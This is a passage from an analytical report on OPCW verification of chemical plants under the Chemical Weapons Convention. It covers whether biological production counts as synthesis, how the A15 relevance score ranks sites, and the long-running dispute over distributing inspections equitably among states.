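Explosives makers alone also seem unlikely to have made the list unmanageable, but the OPCW's totals can't be used to check this because they leave out exempt sites. The exemption does not cover every explosives company. A site that made TNT and also sold dinitrotoluene, an intermediate for TNT, would probably lose the exemption because the United Nations classes dinitrotoluene as a toxic substance rather than an explosive.

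Negotiators could instead have defined relevance by the type of reaction. In early 1991, Sweden proposed a fourth schedule listing production processes, including the five in Mathews's table. Such a list could have covered a small plant that carries out phosphorylation while leaving out an ethylene cracker, without any exemption for hydrocarbons. But companies would have had to reveal more about their processes, and states would have had to keep the list up to date.

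### Whether fermentation is synthesis

Both triggers cover only chemicals that a site "produced by synthesis". The negotiators could not agree whether synthesis should include biochemical reactions. According to Mathews in CBWCB, they chose the phrase because governments could interpret it either way.

A company can make ethanol from ethylene in a chemical reactor or from sugar with yeast, and the product is the same molecule with the same registry number. Britain requires companies to count only the ethanol made from ethylene. Its guidance says the definition of a DOC does not cover chemicals "produced biologically". The treaty's definition has no such exception and does not depend on how a chemical is made, so the British position has to rest on the words "by synthesis".

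The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose experts advise the Director-General, took the opposite view. Its working group on the growing overlap between chemistry and biology concluded that the phrase should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance. The Board endorsed this reading in 2012, and the working group explained its reasons in the OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014).

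One reason was the growth of biological production, in which companies use microbes, or enzymes taken from them, to make both bulk and more specialised chemicals. The working group cited an estimate that by 2020 such processes would account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by volume. It expected a significant share of the new plants to make more than 200 tonnes a year. If governments leave these plants out, the list will cover a shrinking part of the industry as companies switch to biological methods.

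The group did not think this made biological plants an immediate danger. It judged that scheduled chemicals would be harder to make as warfare agents by biological methods than by conventional chemistry. It was more concerned about toxins that can kill an adult in doses of a microgram or less, because a biological process could make enough of them for a weapon without a large plant. This supports watching biotechnology closely, but it is a weaker argument for a 200-tonne trigger, which such a plant would never reach.

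In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2012 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Daoudi, Hart and colleagues warned that leaving out biological processes could threaten the treaty. They also wanted states to agree on how far the rules would extend if biological processes were included. They gave the example of a genetically modified crop that a company grows as raw material for a chemical. It is unclear whether the field would then be part of the production facility.

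The problem also arises with more ordinary businesses, such as breweries and distilleries. A brewery reaches 200 tonnes of ethanol with about five million litres of beer at 5 per cent alcohol. The beer's low alcohol content would not exempt the brewery, because the rules set no minimum concentration for DOCs. Governments would have to list many drinks producers and fuel-ethanol plants, and the annual draw could select them for inspection. The working group recognised this difficulty and suggested that a detailed set of exemptions, for example for alcoholic drinks and biofuels, might be scientifically justified.

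Exempting all biological production would exclude the breweries, but also plants that deserve more attention. Drug companies make penicillin, which contains sulfur, by fermentation. Under the Board's reading, a plant that ferments more than 30 tonnes of it a year would be a PSF plant, while under the British reading its output does not count. The boundary is also unclear when a company uses an enzyme to catalyze one step of an otherwise chemical process, and that step may take place in equipment much like that of any other chemical plant.

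The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a company could convert a biological plant to make chemicals of concern. The working group advised the Secretariat to study this, and it wanted the relevance of such plants assessed further before states decided on exemptions or different thresholds. A fermenter designed for living cells in water may be poorly suited to making a nerve agent, but the same site may also have reactors and purification equipment that are easier to adapt.

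### Where the talks stand

The Board can only advise. Member states decide whether to adopt its reading, and they have not taken a common position. By 2014 they were already following different practices in declaring plants that use biological processes. The question remained open after the working group finished, and the Secretariat's work on "production by synthesis" was on the agenda of the Board's twenty-fourth session, according to the OPCW.

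States returned to the subject in 2024 in the Industry Cluster, a series of informal consultations on industry inspections. The OPCW's report for that year lists "bio-mediated processes and highly active pharmaceutical ingredients" as a single topic and records no agreement on it. The UK government welcomed the Cluster's work to reinforce verification only in general terms in its 2026 *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, and British companies still leave fermented chemicals out of their totals.

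States might not need a full amendment to settle the matter. The Conference could adopt an agreed interpretation, as it did for polymers in 1997. Negotiators also allowed technical changes to Part IX through a simplified procedure, partly because they expected chemistry and the industry to develop.

Plants that make highly active pharmaceutical ingredients can stay off the list because they produce so little. These drug ingredients work in very small doses, so a company may need to make only kilograms of them, often in equipment that protects workers from exposure. Fifty kilograms of a drug with a dose of 100 micrograms would be enough for 500 million doses, but it is only one four-thousandth of the 200-tonne limit. The company may make the drug entirely by conventional chemistry, which nobody disputes is synthesis, so a broader reading of that word would not bring the plant onto the list.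 A much lower threshold for highly potent chemicals could bring it onto the list.

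## How a site's relevance is scored

The Secretariat gives some preference to inspecting OCPFs it considers more relevant. A site's relevance is how much it matters to the aims of the Convention, which for an OCPF depends mainly on how easily someone could use the site to make chemical weapons. The Secretariat cannot measure this from The Hague, so it calculates a score from a few facts that governments declare and the date of the last inspection.

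Under Part IX, the draw must take account of the information that the Secretariat has about a site's characteristics and activities, and the score is its way of doing so. Secretariat staff developed the first version, called A14, in 2000, the year in which OCPF inspections began. A revised version, A15, has applied to inspections since January 2012. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) gives the formula:

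A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make unscheduled DOCs, including PSF plants | The number of plants |
| M | The site's total output of unscheduled DOCs | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes a year, 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, 1 for more than 10,000 tonnes |
| G | Product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Presence of a PSF plant | 7 if the site has at least one, otherwise 1 |
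| A | Time since the last inspection | Years since that inspection divided by ten, or 1 if there was none in the past ten years |

### Number of plants and total output

The number of plants can affect the score more than any other factor, because it has no upper limit and the formula raises it to the power of 1.5. Two plants contribute a factor of 2.8, four plants 8 and sixteen plants 64, so doubling the number nearly triples the score. The OPCW does not explain the exponent, but a site with many plants probably has a wider range of equipment, and an unusual activity may be easier to hide among twenty plants than in one.

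For a site that inspectors have never visited, the other factors can together multiply the score by at most 147 (3 × 7 × 7). A site with 28 ordinary plants and the lowest value for everything else scores 148, so it ranks just above a single-plant site with the highest values for output, product group and PSF chemicals.

For total output, by contrast, the middle range gets the highest value. The OPCW gives no reason for this either, but it is probably because these sites are the most adaptable. A site that makes more than 10,000 tonnes a year often has large units that run continuously and make one or two bulk products, and these units would be hard to convert. A site that makes a few thousand tonnes is more likely to produce a variety of pesticides, drug ingredients or other specialised chemicals in general-purpose reactors. A site at the bottom of the scale may have only one small production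 line.

This reasoning is more convincing for the largest sites than for the smallest. A site that makes 600 tonnes a year of twenty drug ingredients may be more adaptable than one that makes 6,000 tonnes of three solvents, but its output counts for only a third as much. The score also changes abruptly at the boundaries between ranges. If a site's output rises from 9,900 to 10,100 tonnes, its score falls by two-thirds.

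### What the product groups contain

The three-digit product group codes in declarations follow a United Nations classification designed for trade statistics. The Secretariat sorts these codes into three classes, shown here with descriptions from the 2022 edition of the OPCW's Handbook.

| Value of G | Product groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hydrocarbons and their simple derivatives (511), alcohols and phenols (512), carboxylic acids (513), organometallic compounds (524), dyes and paints (531–533), perfumes and soaps (551, 553, 554), fertilisers (562), starches and glues (592), explosives (593), fuel additives and antifreeze (597) |
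| 3 | Nitrogen compounds such as aniline (514), other organic chemicals such as ethers (516), inorganic chemicals and salts (522, 523), radioactive materials (525), plastics (571–583), miscellaneous products (598, 599) |
| 7 | Heterocyclic compounds and sulfonamides (515), drug ingredients (541), medicines (542), pesticides and disinfectants (591) |

Heterocyclic compounds have a ring that includes at least one atom other than carbon, such as the sulfur in thiophene. Like sulfonamides, they are common building blocks of drugs and pesticides. Group 541 includes penicillins, other antibiotics and synthetic insulin. Group 542 covers finished medicines for people and animals. Group 591 includes both phosphorus insecticides and weedkillers such as atrazine and diuron, which contain no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

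The Secretariat chose the values based on its inspection experience, and the OPCW does not give a reason for each group's value. Drug and pesticide companies often make many complicated products in the same equipment. Some of those products are toxic, so the plants may also have corrosion-resistant reactors and good ventilation. Makers of acetic acid or antifreeze have less need for these features.

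Even so, the codes describe what a company sells, which is only indirect evidence about its equipment. A company that makes a simple amine for drug manufacturers could belong in group 514, with a value of 3. If it carried out one more reaction and sold the finished drug ingredient, it would belong in group 541 and its score would more than double, even with the same reactors. The OPCW's 2011 note also has no rule for sites with codes from more than one class, although many large sites must have them.

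The list of codes has changed since the Secretariat set the values. *Product Group Codes*, an older version of the list on an Indian government website, also includes "organo-inorganic compounds" in group 515. In trade statistics, this term covers organic compounds with sulfur or phosphorus attached directly to carbon. The 2022 wording of 515 leaves them out, and OPCW now lists one family of such sulfur compounds, the thiuram disulfides used in making rubber, as an example under 516. If the 2011 values still apply, the product factor for a maker of these compounds has fallen from 7 to 3. The old wording made some sense for a weapons treaty, because sarin and VX both contain a bond between phosphorus and carbon. A site that makes unscheduled compounds with such a bond would probably still get the sevenfold increase for having a PSF plant.

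A newer code, 519, covers ethanol, methanol, urea, formaldehyde, two petrol additives and some detergents. It is not in the older list and has no value in the 2011 table. A value of 1 would make sense because these are mostly bulk products, and several of them would previously have shared a code worth 3 with much more varied chemicals.

### PSF plants and earlier inspections

One PSF plant multiplies a site's score by seven, about the same increase as going from one plant to nearly four. Additional PSF plants count only as ordinary plants, and the formula ignores other details that governments declare about PSF plants, such as output ranges. A plant that makes 31 tonnes of one sulfur compound therefore has the same effect on the score as one that makes 5,000 tonnes.

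The 30-tonne trigger also limits what this factor can detect. A site whose only plant makes 29 tonnes each of three PSF chemicals and 114 tonnes of a solvent would score seven times as high if the plant made two more tonnes of any one of the three PSF chemicals.

The time factor lowers a site's score to a tenth in the year after an inspection, regardless of what the site could make. The score then recovers by a tenth of its full value each year until it is back to normal after ten years. The factor affects only sites that inspectors have already visited, which the Secretariat draws separately from the rest. Some governments had complained that inspectors returned to certain sites too soon. In 2019 the Secretariat made further changes to the selection method to make quick repeat visits less likely, according to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023).

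Inspection findings do not directly affect a site's score. Even if inspectors discover that a site can make only one harmless product and would be very difficult to convert, its score will be the same ten years later as before the visit unless the government changes its declaration.

### Examples

The scores in this table are for imaginary sites. Inspectors have visited only the last one.

| Site | N^1.5 | M | G | P | A | Score |
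|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plant making 50,000 tonnes of acetic acid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One plant making 600 tonnes of drug ingredients, none of them PSF chemicals | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Nine plants making 200,000 tonnes of alcohols | 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| One PSF plant making 600 tonnes of pesticides | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 49 |
| Four plants making 5,000 tonnes of pesticides, one of them a PSF plant | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1,176 |
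| The same four plants, two years after an inspection | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0.2 | 235 |

The acetic acid plant has the lowest possible score for a site that has not yet been inspected. The pesticide site with four plants scores more than a thousand times as high, although it makes only a tenth as much. The values are rough judgements, and multiplying several of them produces large differences, so the scores do not show that the pesticide site is a thousand times more dangerous.

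Adding a large plant can reduce a site's score. Suppose the pesticide company builds a fifth plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of toluene. The toluene counts towards the total because the site also makes other DOCs, so the value for output falls from 3 to 1. The extra plant raises the first factor from 8 to 11.2. If the product group stays the same, the score falls from 1,176 to 548, even though the four pesticide plants are unchanged.

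The OPCW classes scores below 10 as low, those from 10 up to 100 as medium and those of 100 or more as high. Only 22 per cent of the sites eligible for inspection in 2022 had high scores. The Secretariat divides each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score, and the median that year was 55 in the top third, 9 in the middle third and 1 in the bottom third. OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022) gives almost the same medians for 2021: 47, 9 and 1. A median of 1 means that at least half the sites in the bottom third had no feature that raised their score.

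### What declarations leave out

Apart from the time factor, the score depends entirely on what governments declare, so the common mistakes in the number of plants have a large effect. If a government reports two plants when there are four, the site's score falls by almost two-thirds.

Other mistakes push scores up. Some governments wrongly declare pesticide and medicine formulators, whose product groups are worth 7, so these sites could rank above a genuine producer of solvents. A plastics maker listed by mistake would get a value of 3. The OPCW acknowledged in 2011 that inaccurate declarations could lead it to concentrate on irrelevant sites.

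The Secretariat tries to correct the data before each year's draw. Gulay and Forman (2015) told diplomats in *Data Analytics and the CWC* that staff check the declarations, run several trial selections and ask for clarification where necessary. These checks can catch missing or contradictory entries, but a wrong number of plants may look plausible until an inspector counts them.

Even a flawless declaration leaves out two facts that matter a great deal for converting a plant: whether it works in batches or continuously, and whether it is dedicated to one product or is multipurpose, meaning that the company switches it between products. In a batch plant, workers fill a reactor, run the reaction, then empty and clean the reactor, after which they can use it for something else. In a continuous plant, raw materials flow in and the product flows out without a break, usually through equipment built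 for that process.

A dedicated plant that makes 50,000 tonnes a year of the weedkiller glyphosate, which contains phosphorus, scores 49. A multipurpose batch plant that makes 900 tonnes of various amines, none of them PSF chemicals, scores 3. The batch plant could well be easier to convert to a new chemical, but the score reflects only the glyphosate company's greater experience with phosphorus.

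### The 2008 proposal for fuller declarations

Governments had been unhappy with A14 for years. In February 2004, American officials held a workshop in The Hague on a rival selection method they had developed with Switzerland. US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), a cable to Washington, reports that some delegates expressed a thorough dislike of A14 and that nobody argued it met the treaty's requirements or could not be improved. Part of the complaint was that A14 gave governments no say in which sites were chosen, so it is not clear evidence that A14 ranked sites badly.

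In April 2008, a conference of all member states agreed that it was desirable to direct more inspections to the most relevant OCPFs. In June the Secretariat proposed a new declaration form on which governments would state whether each site used batch or continuous processes and whether its plants were dedicated or multipurpose. The Director-General also suggested voluntary measures, including amended product group codes.

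When governments discussed the new form in February 2009, they focused on the extra work for companies and national authorities and asked for clearer definitions. "Dedicated" and "multipurpose" would have been hard to define. For example, a plant with adaptable reactors might make the same product all year because that product sells well, so it would be dedicated in how the company uses it but multipurpose in what it could make.

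The American position appears in the US State Department's *CWC* (2009), a cable instructing diplomats for the next round of talks in April. The United States supported the aim of focusing on relevant sites but was reluctant to change the form permanently without evidence of a benefit. It wanted to know how the change would affect inspections, and wanted inspectors to keep visiting a mix of high-, medium- and low-scoring sites. American officials had looked at the seven OCPFs inspected in the United States in 2008 and concluded that the extra information would not have led inspectors to more relevant sites, meaning batch or multipurpose ones.

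Seven sites were too few to settle the question. They were 6 per cent of the 118 OCPFs that inspectors visited that year, and all were in one country. The existing method had also selected all of them. To find out whether a new method would have chosen better sites, the officials would have had to look at both the sites that inspectors visited and those they did not.

The State Department recognised that it needed more evidence and asked the Secretariat for an unclassified study of the equipment and type of process at high-, medium- and low-scoring sites, covering all 118 inspections. Such a study could have shown whether A14 was already identifying batch and multipurpose plants. The new questions would have added little if most high-scoring sites had such plants and most low-scoring ones did not, but the case for asking them would have been strong if the two groups had looked much alike.

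The talks also became tied to a separate dispute over how dilute a mixture of certain Schedule 2 chemicals had to be to be exempt from declaration. Western countries disagreed among themselves about the limit. The State Department saw signs that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, might hold up stronger checks on OCPFs until the Western countries agreed.

To protect countries that ignored the voluntary measures, the American instructions barred inspectors from recording a problem when a company or government did not use the amended product codes. A voluntary scheme on these terms would have given the Secretariat better information about some countries than others, which makes it a poor basis for comparing their sites.

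### The 2011 choice

The talks continued, and OPCW's *Workshop on Matters Related to Other Chemical Production Facilities* (2009) announced a two-day workshop for that November. The Executive Council then asked two ambassadors, Fauziah Mohamad Taib of Malaysia and Pieter de Savornin Lohman of the Netherlands, to lead consultations on selecting sites. In June 2011 they recommended that the Director-General improve the targeting of inspections "without the need for States Parties to provide additional information in declarations".

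The Director-General therefore turned A14 into A15 by changing the product group values and keeping the rest of the formula. The other main change was to divide the uninspected sites into separate pools by score. The OPCW described the new arrangement as an interim measure until governments agreed on a permanent method.

The Secretariat could introduce new values for the product groups at once, without requiring companies to complete new forms or anyone to define a multipurpose plant. The new values also let inspectors' experience influence the score. If inspectors had repeatedly found adaptable equipment at drug and pesticide sites, a higher value for those groups would raise the scores of similar sites they had not yet visited.

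But a group value can reflect only what is typical of a whole industry, so it cannot distinguish a dedicated pesticide plant from a multipurpose one with the same code. The 2008 proposal would have distinguished them with two questions that most plant managers could answer from memory. This seems like little extra work for companies that already have to count their plants and add up their output, so the stronger objections were the lack of definitions and the lack of evidence that the answers would help.

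### How well the scores match what inspectors see

The only evidence for A15's accuracy in the OPCW's 2011 note is the OPCW's statement that A15 corresponds more closely than A14 to the relevance of sites that inspectors had previously visited. The note does not quantify the improvement, explain how inspectors judged relevance, give the number of sites compared, or mention the study of 118 inspections that the United States had requested.

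The comparison was also a fairly easy test for A15, because the Secretariat used its experience of past inspections to set the new product values and then judged the result against past inspections. A better test would be to calculate scores before a year's inspections, have inspectors rate each site's equipment without seeing its score, and compare the ratings with the scores. This would require little extra work at the sites, because inspectors already ask about reactors and whether a plant can switch between products.

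The Secretariat's annual reports on selection cannot show whether A15 scores reflect a site's relevance, because they use A15 itself as the measure of relevance. OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2015), for example, presents it as a success that high-scoring sites made up 17 per cent of inspectable sites but 47 per cent of those inspected in 2014. This is evidence that the draw favoured sites with high scores, but the percentages would be the same even if the scores had little to do with how easily a site could make weapons.

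Later proposals have concerned how the draw uses the score. In OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020), the Secretariat found that a site's score had little effect on its chance of selection once it was in a pool. It concluded that the method only partly achieved its goals and recommended changing the probability calculation to favour the most relevant sites in each pool. The 2022 and 2023 reports repeated the finding but dropped the recommendation and concluded that the method achieved its goals.

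Making the draw follow the scores more closely would improve it only if the scores are reasonably accurate. At present, if a government reports two plants at a site that has four, the site may still land in the same pool, where the error has little effect on its chance of inspection. With a more sensitive draw, the same error would change that chance more.

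## The dispute over equitable geographical distribution

The relevance score ranks sites, but the Secretariat must also decide how many inspections each country receives. Paragraph 11 of Part IX lists three factors for weighting the random draw: "equitable geographical distribution of inspections", the information the Secretariat has about each site, and proposals by states. The Convention does not define "equitable", and governments have argued about it since OCPF inspections began in 2000.

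### Three readings of the phrase

An equitable distribution of inspections could give every state with OCPFs the same chance of being inspected, regardless of the size of its industry. It could instead give every site the same chance, so that states with more sites receive more inspections. Or it could send inspectors where the risk is greatest, so that the number of inspections in each state reflects the risk its sites pose.

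The choice makes a large difference both to a state with one OCPF and to a state with 400. The table applies equal chances for states and equal chances for sites to the 2024 totals of 137 inspections, 80 states and 4,441 inspectable sites, leaving out relevance scores.

| | State with one site | State with 400 sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal chances for states** | | |
| Expected inspections a year | 1.7 | 1.7 |
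| Average wait for any one site | 7 months | 234 years |
| **Equal chances for sites** | | |
| Expected inspections a year | 0.03 | 12.3 |
| Average wait for any one site | 32 years | 32 years |

If every state had an equal chance of selection, the only factory in the smaller state would be inspected almost twice a year, the most the treaty permits for any one site, while a factory in the larger state would probably never be inspected. If every site had an equal chance instead, the two factories would be equally likely to be inspected, but the government of the larger state would host about a dozen inspections a year.

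If inspections followed risk, the result would depend on what the factories make. Suppose the lone site makes pesticides and has a relevance score of 1,176, while the other state has 400 single-plant makers of acetic acid that score 1 each. A draw weighted only by score would choose the pesticide site nearly three times as often as all 400 acetic acid sites combined.

Other parts of the treaty offer conflicting evidence of what the negotiators meant. Under Article VIII, states must divide seats on the Executive Council with regard to both "equitable geographical distribution" and "the importance of chemical industry". Because geography and the size of a country's industry are separate considerations there, it is harder to argue that "geographical distribution" in Part IX means distribution in proportion to industry. It is harder still to argue that the phrase covers risk, because paragraph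 11 already has a separate factor for the characteristics of each site.

The annual ceiling on inspections is an argument against giving every state an equal chance of selection. It allows three inspections a year in a state with one site and 20 in a state with 400. The negotiators would have had little reason to set a higher ceiling for large producers if they had expected every state to host the same number of inspections. But the ceiling also prevents inspections from being strictly proportional to the number of sites. If every site had had an equal chance of selection in 2024, a country with more than about 650 sites would have reached its ceiling through OCPF inspections alone.

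### The case for equal chances for states

Every state party to the Convention accepts the same ban, and a violation by a small country is as much a breach as one by a large country, so it seems natural to check them equally. A critic can accept this and still object that the duty to allow inspections applies to every site, so a state with 400 sites must comply at all 400. The best reply is that one converted plant is no less dangerous when the country's other 399 plants comply with the ban.

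Giving states equal chances of inspection also provides assurance about countries with few sites. If chances depended only on the number of sites, a country with one OCPF could go decades without an inspection, and its neighbours would have to trust its declaration.

A serious drawback of this assurance is that inspection rates vary widely between countries. In a 2007 interview, Rogelio Pfirter, then Director-General, said that under such a method inspectors had ended up visiting every facility in countries with seven or ten of them, but less than 1 per cent of those in countries with a large number. The interview is reprinted in *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008), a collection of articles and interviews from the Arms Control Association, an American group.

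Repeat visits have some value, since a government could convert a plant after the inspectors leave. But a visit every few years would deter most such conversions at a much lower cost than a visit every few months. The need for assurance therefore supports a minimum level of inspection for every state, which is a weaker demand than equality.

Equal chances for states would spread visits evenly among governments but place the heaviest burden on companies in countries with small chemical industries. The only organic chemical producer in a small country would have to prepare for inspectors every year, while a competitor in a large producing country might operate for a century without an inspection.

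Small governments may also find each visit harder to handle. OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2008), a background paper for that year's Review Conference, acknowledged that some members have small bureaucracies and limited resources, though in connection with passing national laws. Most governments should still be able to manage one or two inspections a year, and a large producer may have to host a dozen if every site has the same chance of selection. But the larger country's inspections are spread across a bigger industry, and its officials gain experience with each visit.

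### The case for equal chances for sites

In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2007), Pfirter argued for a closer link between inspections and the number of sites. He thought fairness required more inspections in countries with more declared plants. In the interview earlier that year, he had called the change a way to give "a greater sense of equality among member states". Both sides could therefore appeal to equality, since one wanted each state to host the same number of inspections and the other wanted each state's factories to face similar odds of inspection.

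The argument assumes that all OCPFs deserve equal attention, but a multipurpose pesticide site deserves more than an acetic acid plant. Its defenders can reply that the Secretariat knows too little about most sites to rank them reliably. Giving every site an equal chance of selection also prevents owners from working out from the rules that a site is safe from inspection.

Another reason is that a few large producers have many of the sites, so inspectors who rarely visit those countries learn little about most of the world's industry. Suppose the government of the state with 400 sites secretly misused ten of them. Two inspections a year at randomly chosen sites would have about a 5 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the ten, while twelve would have about a 27 per cent chance.

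Large producers can object that this concentrates the work on a few governments. China already hosts regular inspections. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's notice *上海江苏三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察* (2026) reports that inspectors visited three companies in Shanghai and Jiangsu in one week in November, bringing the total for China's civilian industry to 25 inspections for the year and 567 since the treaty took effect. The 25 include inspections under the schedules, so the total can exceed 20 without breaching the ceiling for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. This is a substantial workload for the officials involved, but a typical Chinese company would rarely host a visit.

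In the negotiations, the chemical industry took a position close to equal treatment of sites. In 1990 and 1991, its representatives in essence offered inspectors access to any of their sites at any time, with no right of refusal. That offer supported drawing inspection sites from the whole list, but it did not settle how many inspections each country should host.

Even if every site had an equal chance of selection, countries with few sites would seldom be inspected. On the 2024 figures, a state with one OCPF would have about a 73 per cent chance of going ten years without an inspection. Reducing that chance would require a minimum level of inspection for states with few sites, which means giving up strict equality among sites.

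### The case for following risk

The treaty covers OCPFs because someone could use them to make chemical weapons, so inspections are most useful where that would be easiest. Oliver Meier of the Arms Control Association wrote in 2008 that officials and experts regarded only 10 to 15 per cent of OCPFs as especially suited to making such weapons. If that is right, selecting sites with equal probability would, on average, send at least 85 per cent of inspections to less suitable sites.

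To act on this argument, the Secretariat has to know which sites matter most, and there is little published evidence that its relevance score is accurate. A rough ranking is probably still better than none, provided that inspectors also visit some sites with low scores. Otherwise, a government that wanted to cheat could do so at a low-scoring plant.

The political objection is that "risk" can refer to a factory or to the country it is in. Donald Mahley, a senior American arms control official, blurred the two in a February 2008 interview with the Arms Control Association. He wanted the OPCW to redirect some effort towards "unscheduled producers in some of the Third World countries" instead of returning to Western facilities where earlier inspections had found no sign of a threat.

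According to Meier, some non-aligned countries already suspected that talk of relevant sites was a way to portray them as less trustworthy than industrialised states. They also worried that a shift towards inspecting OCPFs would increase developing countries' share of inspections, because chemical production was moving away from North America, Western Europe and Japan, and many of the new plants were OCPFs.

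Supporters of targeting can point out that the relevance score does not depend on a site's country or that country's foreign policy. This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate discrimination, but not to the practical worry, because inspectors will still go more often to wherever companies build adaptable plants. Governments that see inspections mainly as a burden for states to share will object to this shift, while those that see them as a check on equipment have no reason to object, since the equipment has moved too.

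### The claim that listed chemicals should come first

In November 2007, Cuba's ambassador, Oscar de los Reyes Ramos, said on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) that verification must "correspond to the hierarchy of risks inherent to the respective category of chemicals". Meier, who quoted the statement, took it to imply that OCPFs mattered less and that the existing approach to them needed no fundamental reform. The Movement includes India and Iran, and China regularly joins its statements at the OPCW.

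The treaty's rules become lighter from Schedule 1 down to OCPFs. Supporters of the claim infer that the negotiators ranked the categories by risk, and that inspectors should divide their time accordingly. The weakness in this argument is that a ranking of chemicals may not apply to factories. A plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical in bulk may be harder to convert to weapons production than a multipurpose plant that makes none of the listed chemicals. Pfirter considered OCPFs a "risk category" in their own right.

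Inspectors had also given the listed chemicals priority for years. By the end of 2007, according to the OPCW, they had inspected each Schedule 1 facility an average of 6.7 times and each Schedule 2 facility an average of 2.5 times. They had inspected half of the Schedule 3 sites but only about 11 per cent of OCPFs. The OPCW considered the level of inspection adequate for the three schedules but too low for OCPFs.

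The order has since reversed at the lower end of the hierarchy. In 2024, inspectors visited 2.7 per cent of inspectable Schedule 3 sites and 3.1 per cent of inspectable OCPFs. A government that takes the hierarchy literally has a fair but minor complaint, because moving two inspections from OCPFs to Schedule 3 sites would have restored the order.

A hierarchy of chemicals can only settle how many inspections each category should get. It leaves open whether OCPF inspections should be distributed according to the number of states, the number of sites or the relevance scores.

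### Equal chances in practice, 2000 to 2007

When OCPF inspections began in April 2000, the Secretariat selected sites with a computer program that in effect drew a state first and then one of its sites. Every state with OCPFs was equally likely to be drawn, regardless of how many it had. The program did not take states' proposals into account because only the states could agree on how to use them.

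By the end of 2007, inspectors had visited 521 of more than 4,560 inspectable OCPFs. If those visits had been divided equally among 80 states, each state would have had six or seven sites inspected. As Pfirter described, that would cover nearly all the sites in a country with seven but less than 1 per cent of those in a country with 1,000.

Governments discussed alternatives for years in the Industry Cluster, including a Swiss and American proposal, but could not agree on one. In March 2007, Pfirter announced that the Secretariat itself would change the method. He presented the change as technical and left the more political issues to the member states.

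Pfirter recalled "an enormous sense of relief and support from the majority of countries". Most countries would probably host fewer inspections under a method that takes account of how many sites each has, which helps to explain this reaction. If every state has an equal chance of selection, each hosts the same number of inspections, whereas if every site has an equal chance, a country hosts more than that only if it has more sites than the average, which was about 56 per state in 2024. A few very large producers pull the average up, so most countries are probably below it.

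The Secretariat published its new method in May 2007 and began using it on 1 January 2008. The number of inspections a country can expect now depends on how many OCPFs it has and on their relevance scores. This number rises more slowly than the number of sites, so a state with 400 sites hosts more inspections than a state with one, but far fewer than 400 times as many. The method gives some weight to all three readings of the phrase.

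Pfirter told governments that it was only an interim measure. A definitive method would have to include proposals by states, and the Conference would have to approve the arrangements for them.

### From the 2008 Review Conference to the 2011 revision

Member states hold a Review Conference about every five years to examine how the treaty is working. The distribution among countries was already changing by the time the April 2008 conference endorsed a focus on more relevant OCPFs.

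In its March 2009 instructions to American diplomats, the US State Department reported that inspections in the first year had shifted towards states with more declared sites, and that a larger percentage had gone to sites with high or medium relevance scores. It told them to support the method for another year, but also to let other governments speak first and to note any criticism, so it evidently expected some countries to be unhappy.

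The Executive Council said twice in early 2010 that industry inspections should concentrate on the sites that matter most to the Convention. The two ambassadors' report of June 2011 led to the A15 score and the separate selection pools.

This revision mainly concerned which sites inspectors visit within each country. According to OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), the distribution of inspections among countries would stay essentially the same. One reason is that the Secretariat ranks the sites within each country, divides each ranking into thirds, and then combines the thirds into pools that cover all countries. The top third of a country's sites goes into the pool that receives most of the inspections, even if those sites would all rank low in another country.

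Risk therefore affects which of a country's factories are inspected more than it affects how inspections are divided among countries. This suited both the governments that wanted better targeting and those that feared a shift of inspections towards them, whom the OPCW assured that their totals would hardly change.

### What later conferences and Council debates added

The Review Conferences of 2013, 2018 and 2023 left the interim method in place. The 2013 conference agreed on a final report, but the other two ended without one amid disputes over chemical weapons use, notably in Syria. The Secretariat made the main later change in 2019, which concerned repeat visits.

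The subject has also faded from the main group statements. NAM and China's *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2023), delivered at that year's Review Conference, asked the OPCW to make trade and cooperation in peaceful chemistry one of its main priorities, but called for "equitable geographic distribution" only in staff recruitment. NAM and China's *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* (2025) repeats the demand about recruitment. Neither statement mentions how the Secretariat selects industrial sites.

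The group also did not mention selection in March 2026, in NAM and China's *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* (2026). In all three statements, the group insists on "non-discriminatory" implementation of the treaty, a principle that a government could use to defend equal chances for states. The omission suggests that selection is no longer a priority for the group, but its members have not necessarily accepted the interim method as permanent.

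Recent Western statements have been about the number of inspections, and in March 2026 the UK government repeated its support for the planned increase. More inspections would ease the dispute, because inspectors could visit small producers more often without visiting large ones less, but governments would still have to decide how to distribute the inspections.

Practical obstacles may now affect the distribution of inspections as much as the formula does. Security problems and restrictions threaten the 2026 plan. If they led the Secretariat to replace visits to some countries with visits elsewhere, the distribution would depend partly on where inspectors could travel.

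### Who gains and who loses

The interests of individual states correspond poorly to the division between industrialised and developing countries that accounts of the dispute often describe, although the exchange between Mahley and the Non-Aligned Movement fits it fairly well. Asian states, including China and India as well as Japan, declare most OCPFs. In its 2009 instructions, the US State Department described Asia and the Western group together as "the developed regions" and noted that their share of inspections had grown.

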